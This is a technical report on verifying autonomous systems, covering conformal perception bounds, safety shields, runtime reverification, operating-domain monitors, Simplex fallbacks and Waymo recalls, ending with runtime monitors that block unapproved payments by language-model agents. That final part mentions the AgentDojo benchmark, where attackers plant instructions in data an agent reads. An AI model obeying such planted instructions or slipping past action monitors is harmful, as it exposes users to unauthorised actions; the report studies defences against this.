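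The corridor robot from an earlier example shows how assuming the largest error everywhere can make a safe robot appear unsafe. Each second, its offset from the centre line becomes half the previous offset, give or take an error, and the walls are 1.2 metres away. Suppose the error is at most 0.1 metres in most of the corridor but can reach 0.7 metres beside a bright window, which the robot passes in one second. If the analysis uses 0.7 metres throughout, it finds that a robot starting on the centre line could be 0.7 metres off after one second, 1.05 after two and 1.225 after three, which is past the wall. If the analysis applies the larger error only beside the window, it finds that the offset stays below 0.2 metres before the window, reaches at most 0.8 there and then shrinks again.

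### Bounds that depend on the state

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) calculate bounds of this kind in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. They divide the state space into boxes and, for each recorded run, take the largest perception error in each box. They share the 5% budget among the boxes instead of the time steps. With nine boxes and equal shares, a finite bound needs only 179 runs through each box.

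A search program chooses the boundaries of the boxes. It gives more weight to places the system visits often and to the early steps of a run, because early uncertainty grows through the rest of the analysis. The researchers use one group of runs to choose the boundaries and another to calculate the bounds, since bounds calculated from the first group would tend to be too small. Verisig, a reachability tool, then uses the bounds to calculate which states the system could be in at each step.

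The guarantee is a probability of at least 95% that the true state stays within the calculated sets at every step of a new run under the same conditions. If none of the sets touches a wall, at least 95% of such runs avoid the walls.

The researchers tested the method on two systems, with 4,000 runs for each, half of which they kept for testing. The first is the mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car must swing back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. A network estimates the car's position from images. The second is a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using lidar. They compared the method with an existing one that optimises a separate bound for each time step.

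| System | Bounds | Total size of calculated sets | Test runs within the bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, 90 steps | Seven regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain car, 90 steps | By time step | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car, 50 steps | Nine regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car, 50 steps | By time step | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

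For the mountain car, the regions made the sets 21% smaller. For the racing car, the area barely changed, but the verified distance to the nearest wall rose from about 20 to 21 centimetres. More regions also require more computation, because a set that overlaps several regions must be followed separately for each. Geng and colleagues reduce this computation by merging similar branches. For the racing car, allowing 50 branches instead of 300 cut the time from 213 to 74 hours and reduced the verified distance by about one centimetre.

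The mountain-car images were blurred, unlike the network's training images. The guarantee still applies because the calibration runs had the same blur. Engineers can therefore use conformal prediction with a network outside its training conditions, as long as the calibration conditions match those in operation.

A failure rate of one run in twenty is also very high for a vehicle. To reduce it to one in a million by this method, engineers would need at least 999,999 calibration runs, which would bring back much of the difficulty of testing on the road.

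### Actions that are safe for every plausible state

Conformal prediction can also supply a shield with a set of plausible states. In the earlier grid example, a robot in cell A1 slid onto the oil because its localisation software reported B1, where moving right is safe. If the software had reported "A1 or B1", the shield could have blocked every action that was unsafe in either cell, including moving right, and the robot could have stayed where it was.

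Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, build shields on this principle. At design time, they assume perfect perception and calculate which actions are acceptable in each state. An action is acceptable if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a few steps is at most *λ*, provided the system makes the best possible choices afterwards. In operation, conformal prediction turns each camera image into a set of possible states, and the shield permits only actions that are acceptable in all of them.

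Their test system is a simulated wheeled robot that stands in for a taxiing aircraft. They collected 5,500 images, used 15% of them for calibration, and divided the robot's position and heading into 15 states. They then tabulated how often the network produced each set of states and used PRISM to calculate the results for runs of up to 30 steps.

Larger sets made failures rarer but more often left the robot stuck with no permitted action, because the plausible states in a set can require opposite turns. With 95% coverage, the robot completed more runs than with an ordinary shield that relies on a single estimate. With the larger sets needed for 99% and 99.5% coverage, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer. The calculation again draws each set independently of the previous one, so it does not account for lasting errors.

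Conformal prediction guarantees the shield only that the set contains the true state with the chosen probability for one new image from the same distribution as the calibration data. If that probability is 95% and errors are independent, the probability that all 30 sets in a run contain the true state is only 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

Scarbro and colleagues do prove a bound for whole runs, but only for perfect perception. If the system starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within *n* steps is at most

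1 − (1 − *λ*)ⁿ

With *λ* = 0.1, the strictest value in the experiments, this bound is 96% over 30 steps, which is almost no guarantee. Lowering it to 3% would require *λ* = 0.001.

The researchers do not prove even that a single action is safe when perception is imperfect, because the shield changes which images the network receives. They calibrated the network on images from randomly chosen positions, but a shielded robot visits some positions more often than others, so its images are not exchangeable with the calibration images. One possible remedy is to run the shielded robot, recalibrate on the images it collects and repeat. However, each recalibration changes the shield, and no one has yet proved that the process converges.

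### A model with ranges and a test of its fit

When conditions change, engineers can collect new calibration data and begin again, but Verisig would need days to repeat its analysis. In their 2025 work on interval Markov models, Peper and colleagues instead estimate whether the old analysis still applies. Their method has three parts:

1. They collect data in the original environment and build an interval Markov model. For each cell of the state space, they count the network's estimates and calculate a range for the probability of each one.
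2. PRISM finds the worst-case safety probability, which is the lowest probability of meeting the requirement for any values within those ranges.
3. They collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely it is that its probabilities lie within the same ranges.

The third part uses Bayesian statistics, which starts with an initial belief and revises it as data arrive. In an invented example, a car has to detect a parked vehicle. The model allows any detection probability between 0.90 and 0.98, and PRISM calculates that at least 97% of runs are safe for any value in that range. Engineers then record 190 detections in 200 attempts in rain. If they start by treating every detection probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, these data make it about 99% probable that the true value lies in the model's range.

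The result is a nested guarantee:

Pr<sub>fit</sub>[ Pr<sub>runs</sub>[the car is safe] ≥ 0.97 ] ≈ 0.99

The inner probability is about runs, at most 3% of which are unsafe if the model fits. The outer one reflects the engineers' knowledge of the rain. Adding the two failure probabilities without distinguishing them would be misleading, because the 1% doubt about the model applies to all rainy runs at once. If the model does not fit, the 97% figure may be wrong for every rainy run, however many the car completes.

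If the engineers recorded only 170 detections in 200 attempts in fog, the probability of a fit would fall to about 1%. They would then have almost no guarantee for fog, although the car might still be safe. Wider ranges from the start would have made a fit more likely, but they would also have lowered the inner figure, because the worst case within them is worse.

Peper and colleagues applied the method to a mountain car with noisy images. They divided its positions and speeds into 1,008 cells and collected 100 images for each. The model had about 23,000 transitions and took 300 seconds to build. Using PRISM, they showed that, from two starting states, the car reaches the goal within 200 steps with probability at least 0.9991.

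Those two states are easy starting points. The goal is at position 0.45, and the car starts at 0.2 or 0.3, at or near its top speed of 0.07 per step, so it is only a few steps away. In the usual version of the problem, the car starts at rest near −0.5 and has to build up speed first. The researchers checked the model's fit with 50 further runs, but the images had the same amount of noise as before, so the check did not test a changed environment.

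They tested changed environments on a simpler synthetic system, in which a simulated agent moves towards a waypoint whose position it estimates with some error. The probability of a fit was between 0.65 and 0.78 for four datasets from the original environment, and zero for ten environments with a constant error added. The separation is clear, but the added errors were large enough to reduce the agent's success rate from 100% to about 50% or less. The researchers left out smaller changes, for which engineers most need a test, because they could not determine which of them the model should still cover.

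The reported figures also fall short of what the theorem requires. The guarantee applies to the whole system only if the new probabilities lie within the ranges in every cell. Peper and colleagues report the median over all cells, because cells with little data give very low values. A median of 0.78 means half the cells have a value of 0.78 or lower, and the car may spend most of its time in those cells.

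The test compares only perception. The method assumes that engineers know exactly how the vehicle moves, so if rain also weakens the brakes, the detection rates may fit perfectly while the safety probability is wrong. Engineers also run the test offline, on data from the new environment that include the true states, so they can use it to decide whether to deploy a vehicle in a second city but not to respond to fog during a trip.

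### Repeating verification during operation

When the environment changes during a mission, the system itself has to obtain new figures and repeat part of the verification. Engineers can prepare for this by leaving unknown probabilities in the model as symbols. *Probabilistic Model Checking Techniques for the Verification and Synthesis of Software Systems* (Alasmari, 2021) describes how a parametric model checker analyses a Markov chain with such symbols and produces a formula instead of a number. Some symbols represent facts about the environment that are unknown before deployment, and others represent settings the system can choose.

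Consider a robot that has to read a door number before it enters a room. Each reading fails with probability *q* and takes two seconds, and the robot can take up to *n* readings. In a Markov chain with one state per reading, the probability of success is

1 − *q*ⁿ

and the longest possible time is 2*n* seconds. The requirements are a success probability of at least 0.99 and a time of no more than ten seconds, so *n* can be at most five. In operation, the robot estimates *q* from its recent readings, puts it into the formula and chooses the smallest *n* that satisfies both requirements.

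| Light | Estimated *q* | *n* = 2 | *n* = 3 | *n* = 4 | *n* = 5 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.99999 | 2 readings |
| Dim | 0.3 | 0.910 | 0.973 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 4 readings |
| Dark | 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.969 | None |

In the dark, no setting satisfies the requirements, so the robot has to do something else, such as call for help. The model checker derives the formulas at design time, and the robot then needs only a few multiplications to evaluate them. For realistic systems, however, the formulas can be very long and take a great deal of computing to derive.

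Radu Calinescu and colleagues set out a complete procedure of this kind, called ENTRUST, in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017). One of their examples is an underwater vehicle that can change its speed and switch its sensors on and off. At design time, engineers can prove that the controller never deadlocks and that the vehicle can always reach a failsafe mode. They cannot yet verify three other requirements, because these depend on how often each sensor delivers a measurement in the water. In operation, the vehicle measures those rates, uses them to complete a Markov model, and uses PRISM to verify the requirements. If its current settings no longer meet the requirements, the vehicle searches for settings that do, and switches to the failsafe mode if there are none.

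*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023), a later study by some of the same researchers, adds ranges for the unknown rates. It simulates an underwater vehicle that inspects the six mooring chains of floating wind turbines and cleans off marine growth with a water jet. An attempt to clean a chain can succeed, fail or, very rarely, cause serious damage. The vehicle has to clean as many chains as it can while keeping the probability of damage at or below 5% and using no more energy than it has left.

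A plan specifies which of the remaining chains to clean and which to skip. Before each attempt, the vehicle updates its estimates and checks every plan. In the published run, it considered eight plans at the third chain, all of which included cleaning that chain. At first all eight met the requirements, and it chose the one that cleaned the most chains. After one failed attempt, seven plans still met the requirements, and after a second, five did. The third attempt succeeded.

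Model checking took nearly all the computing time, and updating the estimates took very little. Six chains allow 64 plans, and the number halves with each chain the vehicle passes, so the check is slowest at the start. Zhao and colleagues consider the delay acceptable for this mission, where the vehicle can wait beside a chain for the result. Twenty chains, however, would allow more than a million plans, and other systems, such as a car in traffic, cannot stop to wait. In *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019) require in general that the new evidence be complete before the system does anything that the old evidence does not cover.

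### Slow estimates and rare events

Repeated verification is only as good as the estimates that go into it. For events that occur fairly often, such as failed cleaning attempts, Zhao and colleagues combine an initial estimate with what the vehicle has observed. If the initial rate is *λ*₀, engineers trust it as much as *t*₀ hours of observation, and the vehicle records *k* events in *t* hours, the new estimate is

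(*t*₀*λ*₀ + *k*) / (*t*₀ + *t*)

Suppose engineers expect one failure per 100 hours and weight this estimate as if it came from 1,000 hours of operation. In stronger currents, the true rate is ten times as high, and the vehicle records ten failures in its first 100 hours. The updated estimate is 20 failures in 1,100 hours, or 1.8 per 100 hours, less than a fifth of the true rate. If the engineers had given their estimate a weight of only 10 hours, the updated estimate would be 9.2 per 100 hours, close to the true rate. But with that weight, a single failure in the first hour would raise the estimate to ten per 100 hours, even if conditions were normal.

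The vehicle's history has the same effect as a strong initial belief. After 1,000 calm hours, the estimate takes a long time to reflect a change because the formula weights old and new observations equally. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding a method that detects when a rate changes, so that the estimate can start afresh. They also replace *λ*₀ and *t*₀ with ranges, which produces a range of estimates. If the true rate lies outside the initial range, the calculated range can narrow and still exclude the true rate until enough observations accumulate.

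The rate of serious damage is harder to estimate because such damage should never happen. Ten hours without damage rule out only rates above about 0.3 per hour at 95% confidence. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask experts for a partial belief, such as a 90% probability that the rate is no more than one per 10,000 hours. They calculate the highest and lowest estimates across all beliefs consistent with that statement.

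In this example, the upper estimate never falls below one per 10,000 hours, however long the vehicle operates without damage. The experts' statement allows a rate of exactly one per 10,000 hours, and the calculation has to include the least favourable case. The long-run result therefore depends mainly on the experts, and a mission without accidents cannot correct their estimate if it was too optimistic.

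### Data that depend on the system's own choices

Any system that acts on its estimates changes the data it later collects, as the shield for the taxiing robot did when it changed which images the camera recorded. A vehicle that stops cleaning in strong currents after a few failures collects no more data about cleaning in those conditions. If the failures were bad luck, its estimate stays too pessimistic, and it keeps skipping chains it could have cleaned.

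An optimistic estimate tends to correct itself because the vehicle keeps trying and records the failures, but each failure uses energy and risks damage. To avoid both problems, engineers could have the vehicle make occasional attempts under controlled conditions just to collect data.

The state-dependent bounds have the same limitation. Geng and colleagues collected all their runs with the controller they were verifying. If engineers adjust that controller, the racing car may enter the corner further from the wall, where the lidar network makes different errors. The bounds then need new calibration runs, even though the road and the network haven't changed.

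### When the model lacks a state

All these methods update numbers in a model whose structure engineers fixed at design time. In the door-number example, the formula 1 − *q*ⁿ assumes that each reading fails independently of the others. Suppose someone has put posters over 30% of the door numbers, and the robot always reads the others correctly. The robot estimates *q* as 0.3, calculates a success probability of 0.992 for four readings and reports that it meets the requirement. But it succeeds at only 70% of doors, however many readings it takes. No single value of *q* makes the formula correct for two, three and four readings. The model needs a new state, "number covered", and a different action for that state.

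Weyns and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a model's input values from uncertainty about its structure. The causes they list for structural uncertainty include parts that engineers knowingly left out and changes to the system since they built the model. Repeated verification handles uncertainty about input values, but when the structure is uncertain, it can produce a precise result from a model that does not match the actual situation.

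The other methods in this section have similar gaps. The conformal shield selects its sets from 15 states, so if the robot has left the taxiway, no set can contain its true state. The interval model of Peper and colleagues has ranges only for the estimates and cells in its grid. If an underwater vehicle gets caught in a fishing net, a model with only "cleaned", "failed" and "damaged" will probably count this as a failed attempt and may recommend another.

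People usually have to add the missing state. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that building the structure takes expert knowledge of both the robot and its environment, and Weyns and colleagues expect some new evidence to come from human experts even during operation. Until those experts have changed the model and verified it again, the system has no valid verification result for its current situation.

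## How does a system notice that it has left its verified conditions, and what can it do then?

When a model no longer fits, the system itself has to detect the problem and respond safely until experts have revised the model. It can do so only if engineers have stated the conditions under which their verification results hold, in a form that a program can check.

### From "light rain on a motorway" to measurements

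That statement is the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which engineers design a system. Leahy and colleagues quote the car industry's definition, in which these conditions can include weather, places, times of day and road or traffic features. Standards such as ISO 34503 and the British PAS 1883, both cited in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024), help engineers describe these conditions consistently.

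"Light rain on a motorway" is too vague for a monitor. Engineers might replace it with limits like these, whose values are only illustrative:

| Phrase | Measurable condition | Source | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rain | At most 2.5 mm per hour, averaged over five minutes | Rain sensor | A cloudburst that has just begun |
| On a motorway | Position on a listed stretch of road, known to within 2 m | Satellite positioning and a map | A lane that closed this morning |
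| Clear view (implied) | Visibility of at least 150 m | Camera or lidar | Spray from a lorry about to pull in ahead |

Each measurement has its own delay. If the rain jumps from 1 to 10 millimetres per hour, the five-minute average takes 50 seconds to pass 2.5. A car at 100 km/h covers about 1.4 kilometres in that time. A shorter average reacts sooner, but a splash from a passing lorry may push it past 2.5.

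A domain can set different limits for different conditions. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) extends the idea of a domain to any computing system and pairs each context with the performance the system provides in it. For the car, the pairs might be 100 km/h in light rain and 80 km/h in heavier rain, so the car could slow down in a cloudburst and continue its trip. Some limits are rules rather than physical constraints. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that is able to cross a crowded hospital corridor but is not allowed to at certain hours.

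The evidence for a system's safety can also vary within its domain. Vin and colleagues analyse an emergency braking system that takes the median of three distance readings, from a laser, a radar and a camera. The makers guarantee the laser's accuracy only in air free of rain and snow, and the radar's only if the car in front is wide enough. They don't guarantee the camera's. When both guarantees apply, at least two of the three readings are within the error limit, so engineers can prove that the median is too. In light rain the laser's guarantee lapses. The car may still be within its domain, but the evidence for its safety then comes from simulated tests.

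### Outside the conditions, or wrong about them

Leahy and colleagues distinguish a system that is outside its intended conditions from one whose model describes those conditions wrongly. If the rain reaches 10 millimetres per hour, the car is outside its domain, and it can slow down or wait for the rain to ease. If the rain is light but the road surface is so worn that the brakes achieve only half the deceleration the proof assumes, the model is wrong. Every condition in the table still holds, so a monitor for the domain reports nothing. Every other car with the same model is also at risk on that road.

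To detect that its model has stopped matching the world, a system has to compare the model's predictions with what actually happens, as a monitor derived from a proof does. Leahy and colleagues consider such detection an open research need because existing monitors and detectors of unfamiliar data were not designed for it.

Separate monitors for the requirement and the assumption help to tell such cases apart. Aniculăesei (2024), in *Engineering of Safety in Automated Safety-Critical Systems*, derives monitors from written assumptions about the environment, since a monitor that checks only requirements cannot detect a failed assumption. The thesis applies this to a service robot on a hospital ward and to a function that estimates a car's speed, where one monitor checks the error in GPS data. Two verdicts give four combinations:

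| | Requirement satisfied so far | Requirement violated |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumption holds** | Normal operation | An assumption is missing, or the program differs from the model |
| **Assumption fails** | The guarantee has lapsed, but nothing has gone wrong yet | The system has failed outside its conditions |

A violation while the stated assumption holds tells engineers the most, because a proof that fits the system rules it out.

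### Learning the boundary from simulated failures

Engineers often do not know at what point a learned component starts to fail. Cluitmans, in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, applies a framework by Hazem Torfah and colleagues that finds the boundary from simulated successes and failures. In outline, the method works as follows:

1. A program generates scenarios with different weather, light and traffic, and the complete system drives through each one in a simulator.
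2. Engineers label each moment according to whether the vehicle breaks its safety requirement within the next few seconds.
3. They keep only quantities that a monitor can observe in operation, such as rain, time of day and speed. They leave out the vehicle's true position, which only the simulator can supply.
4. A learning algorithm finds a rule that predicts the labels.
5. Engineers test the rule in new simulations, add the cases it got wrong to the data, and repeat.

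The labels refer to the near future because an alarm at the moment the system leaves its verified conditions gives it no time to return to a safe state. Cluitmans uses decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no tests, because people can read them and they train quickly.

In an invented example, 1,000 simulated drives produce the rule "raise an alarm if the rain exceeds 2 millimetres per hour and the speed exceeds 90 km/h". A monitor using this rule raises an alarm in 200 of the drives, 150 of which end in failure. Eight of the other 800 drives also fail, so the monitor catches 150 of the 158 failures and raises 50 unnecessary alarms. A further test for the time of day would catch the eight missed failures if they all happened at dusk, but no rule of this kind would catch them if they depended on something the monitor cannot observe.

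Engineers need about 3,000 new drives with neither an alarm nor a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 drives without an alarm ends in failure. This conclusion applies only to the mixture of scenarios that the simulator generates. The more recent *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Torfah, Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes a model-based approach in which the monitor predicts violations from a learned Markov model.

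### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A proof usually depends on several assumptions, and a monitor can rarely confirm any of them with certainty. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, estimate how likely it is that the guarantee applies at a given moment. They first verify the system under explicit assumptions, combined in a logical formula such as "*A*₁ and *A*₂". They then build a monitor for each assumption that outputs the probability that it holds, and calibrate the monitor on recorded data. When a well-calibrated monitor outputs 0.8, the assumption holds about 80% of the time. Finally, they combine the outputs to match the formula. For "*A*₁ and *A*₂", they multiply outputs of 0.9 and 0.8 to get 0.72.

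Multiplying the probabilities treats the assumptions as independent, but Ruchkin and colleagues warn that violations can share a cause. When two assumptions must both hold and both are likely, multiplying can overestimate the probability only slightly. If each has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.81, and the true value lies between 0.80 and 0.90 however they depend on each other. The overestimate is more serious for redundant sensors. If the guarantee needs only one of two sensors and each works with a probability of 0.9, assuming independence gives 0.99. If fog disables both at once, the true probability is 0.90, and the chance of losing the guarantee is ten times the calculated value.

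The researchers tested the method on two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. Each score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen safe moment receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| | Mountain car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Reach the hilltop within 110 steps | Stay 10 to 50 m from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds |
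| First assumption | Starting position and sensor noise lie in the verified region | Position and heading lie in the verified region |
| Second assumption | The car moves as modelled, on the gentler of two hills | The vehicle moves as modelled, which a stuck fin can prevent |
| Runs | 2,002 | 194 |
| Safe although an assumption failed | 18% | 6% |
| Score, first monitor | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Score, second monitor | 0.67 | 0.66 |
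| Score, product of both | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The product predicted safety better than either monitor alone. But it overstated the chance of safety on both systems, by about 18 percentage points on average in its worst confidence range. Stricter calibration removed this overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the car. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the result as an early warning instead of a final verdict on safety.

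The method also depends on failed assumptions usually leading to failures, as they did here. It would work poorly with a more cautious proof. In the earlier obstacle-avoidance example, the simplest abstraction verified only 22% of the safe starting states, so an alarm outside the verified states would often be unnecessary.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs, also called out-of-distribution detectors, estimate whether a camera image resembles the images on which engineers tested a network, since no instrument measures this directly. One common type measures how far the values that the network's neurons produce for the image are from those they produce for training images. Another uses a second network trained to compress and rebuild the training images. If it rebuilds a new image badly, the image is probably unfamiliar.

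Cheng et al. (2023) list monitoring of the network's internal decisions alongside three ways to detect perception errors that also work for software without learning:

- **Redundancy:** a second system disagrees with the first.
- **Domain knowledge:** the output is implausible, such as a pedestrian five metres tall.
- **Consistency over time:** a car disappears for one frame and then returns.

An unfamiliar image may be harmless. Ruchkin and colleagues point out that if a detector flags an image of a stop sign as unfamiliar, it is unclear how much this weakens a guarantee against collisions. The network may still recognise the sign, or the car may already be stopping for a queue. Familiar images can also cause failures. TaxiNet put the aircraft's heading in the wrong band for 30% of Boeing's labelled images.

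### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one frame in 1,000 is outside the domain. A detector flags 99% of these frames, and also flags 1% of the frames inside the domain. For a million frames, the counts are:

| | Frames | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 1,000 | 990 |
| Inside the domain | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,980 |

Only 990 of the 10,980 alarms, about 9%, are correct. At ten frames per second, the detector raises about 360 false alarms an hour, one every ten seconds. A car that stopped for each of them would be useless and might cause accidents.

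To make half the alarms correct at the same sensitivity, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1%. The share of correct alarms also depends on where the car drives. On a foggy coast where one frame in ten is outside the domain, about 92% of the original detector's alarms are correct. In the original example, the absence of an alarm is much stronger evidence than an alarm, since only about one unflagged frame in 99,000 is outside the domain.

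Engineers can also make the system wait for three alarms in a row before it responds. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in a million frames, and almost all remaining alarms would be correct. But an oddly painted lorry that causes one false alarm will probably keep causing them while it stays in view. Waiting also delays the response to every correct alarm by two frames.

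### When the monitor shares the network

A monitor that reads only the perception network's internal values can miss important errors. Suppose the network produces the same values for a flooded road as for a wet one, because distinguishing them didn't help it in training. The monitor then gives the same result for both, so it accepts the flooded road as familiar even though the network has wrongly classified it as passable. The cruise-control monitor described earlier had the same weakness.

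A monitor that uses a separate source of information, such as a rain sensor or a list of planned road closures, avoids this problem unless the same conditions affect both sources.

### The Simplex architecture

An alarm helps only if a safe response can follow it. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, fixes that response in advance. A complex main controller, which may contain neural networks, runs the system most of the time. A simple controller, which engineers have verified, serves as the fallback. A switching rule determines which controller is active.

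The rule depends on which states are recoverable, meaning that the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. At each decision, the rule checks whether the main controller's command could take the system out of these states before the next decision. If it could, the fallback takes over immediately. The 11.4-metre limit in the earlier braking example is a switching rule of this kind, with full braking as the fallback.

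Switching to the fallback controller too early wastes the main controller's abilities, but the switch must happen while the fallback can still work. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses reachability analysis and reinforcement learning to look for the best rule for when to switch.

The fallback also has to work in the conditions that trigger it. If heavy rain triggers the switch but engineers calculated the switching rule for a dry road, the fallback may brake too late, as in the earlier wet-road example. The fallback's proof therefore has to cover a wider range of conditions than the main controller's.

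### Stopping a car and recovering an aircraft

A car's fallback usually ends with the car stopped, preferably at the roadside. Engineers call this end state a minimal risk condition. Some risk remains, because a car that stops in a fast lane, on a level crossing or in rising water is still in danger, but a stationary car can usually wait for help.

An aircraft can stop while taxiing but not in flight. Suppose an aircraft is sinking at 50 metres per second, and the fallback needs one second to react before it can accelerate the aircraft upwards at 5 metres per second squared. The aircraft loses 50 metres of height during the reaction and another 50²/(2 × 5) = 250 metres before it stops sinking, so the fallback has to take over at least 300 metres above the ground. The aircraft then still needs fuel, control and a place to land, so whether a state is recoverable depends on more than height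 and speed.

The US Air Force has used a system with this structure on F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. Just before it would be too late to avoid the ground, it takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It acts this late because pilots would not accept a system that interrupted normal low flying. It has saved several pilots, including one who had lost consciousness in a hard turn.

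In that system, a human pilot is the main controller. The evidence on learned controllers is more limited, though in 2022 Darren Cofer and colleagues reported a flight test of a collision-avoidance neural network with runtime assurance.

### A robotaxi on a flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. The vehicle detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo's account is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the event in San Antonio.

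The violated property can be written as "the vehicle never enters floodwater that it cannot safely cross". A monitor might not know the water's depth, but it could check the stricter rule that the vehicle stops before reaching any detected water that may be impassable. This check needs only the detection, the distance to the water and the vehicle's speed. At 40 mph and a wet-road deceleration of 3.5 metres per second squared, a car needs about 46 metres to stop, so the monitor should raise an alarm before the car gets that close, unless it has already slowed enough. The filing does not give the distance at which the vehicle detected the water, so we cannot tell from it whether the alarm would have come in time.

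Nothing in the filing indicates that a stated operating condition had failed. Waymo responded by excluding "additional operating conditions" from the approved scope, which suggests that the road and weather had been within it. If so, a monitor that checks whether the vehicle is within its approved scope would have reported nothing. A detector of unfamiliar images would have added little, because the perception system had already recognised the hazard. The fault lay in what the vehicle decided to do next, and the approved scope included conditions in which it did not decide safely.

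Waymo narrowed that scope the same day with weather-related controls and map changes, and applied the limits to all 3,791 affected vehicles. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May. The interim limits depend on the risk of flooding, which is much more common than flooding itself, so they probably also keep vehicles off many passable roads.

A second recall also involved perception. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo vehicles in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs in April 2026 and drove into planned freeway construction zones. In May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction because they either did not recognise the zone or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. A monitor that shared the vehicles' perception could have missed the ramp-closure signs too,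 but a list of planned closures would have been an independent source of information. Waymo's remedy included new software and better advance identification of construction zones. Its freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

In November, Waymo issued another recall over closed freeway lanes, days after California barred its vehicles from freeways, as Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488.

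The rule for school buses is simple to state. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes vehicles that stopped for a bus and then set off again before it switched off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm. A monitor could check that a vehicle that has stopped for a bus stays stopped until the lights are off and the arm is in, if it could observe both. Waymo updated the software and recalled 3,067 vehicles, but violations continued. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that NHTSA was investigating the recall in November 2026. Records from such a monitor would also have helped engineers check whether the update worked.

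## Do these methods work for agents built on language models?

A language model produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are programs that search a database, change a file, send an email or make a payment. The model writes a tool call, such as "pay $100 to account 17", and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text from which the model writes its next call. This is a closed loop like a vehicle's, with tool results in place of sensor readings and tool calls in place of steering commands.

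Nobody can yet prove much about how a large language model chooses its next tool call. A controller monitor doesn't need such a proof, because it checks only the proposed action. Tool calls suit this kind of check well because each has a name and definite arguments, and the software can hold it back until the check is complete. If a payment fails the check, the software can cancel it before sending it, without needing anything like a car's braking distance.

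### From a rule to a check on an action log

Consider the rule "no payment before approval". Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write rules of this kind in temporal logic. For payments, with *p* for the payee, the rule becomes:

□ ∀*p* (pay(*p*) → ◆approved(*p*))

The filled diamond means "at some earlier time". The formula requires that every payment to a payee follow an approval for that payee. It is a safety property, so a monitor can detect any violation from the log so far.

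Suppose a user approves one payment of $100 to account 17, and the agent then attempts four payments. The table compares three versions of the rule.

| Attempted payment | Any earlier approval | Approval for this payee | Exact approval, not yet used |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 to account 17 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| $100 to account 17 again | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| $250 to account 17 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
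| $100 to account 42 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

The formula corresponds to the middle version. For the strictest one, the monitor keeps a list of unused approvals, each with a payee and an amount. When the agent proposes a payment, the monitor looks for an exact match, removes it from the list and lets the call through. If there is no match, it blocks the call. It has to remove the approval before the payment starts, or an agent that gets no reply from the bank could try again and pay twice.

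The check works only if the log contains approvals. Kekatos and colleagues looked for them in 6,899 recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads, and found none. Each run has a single user message at the start, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything, and the rule flags every payment in such logs.

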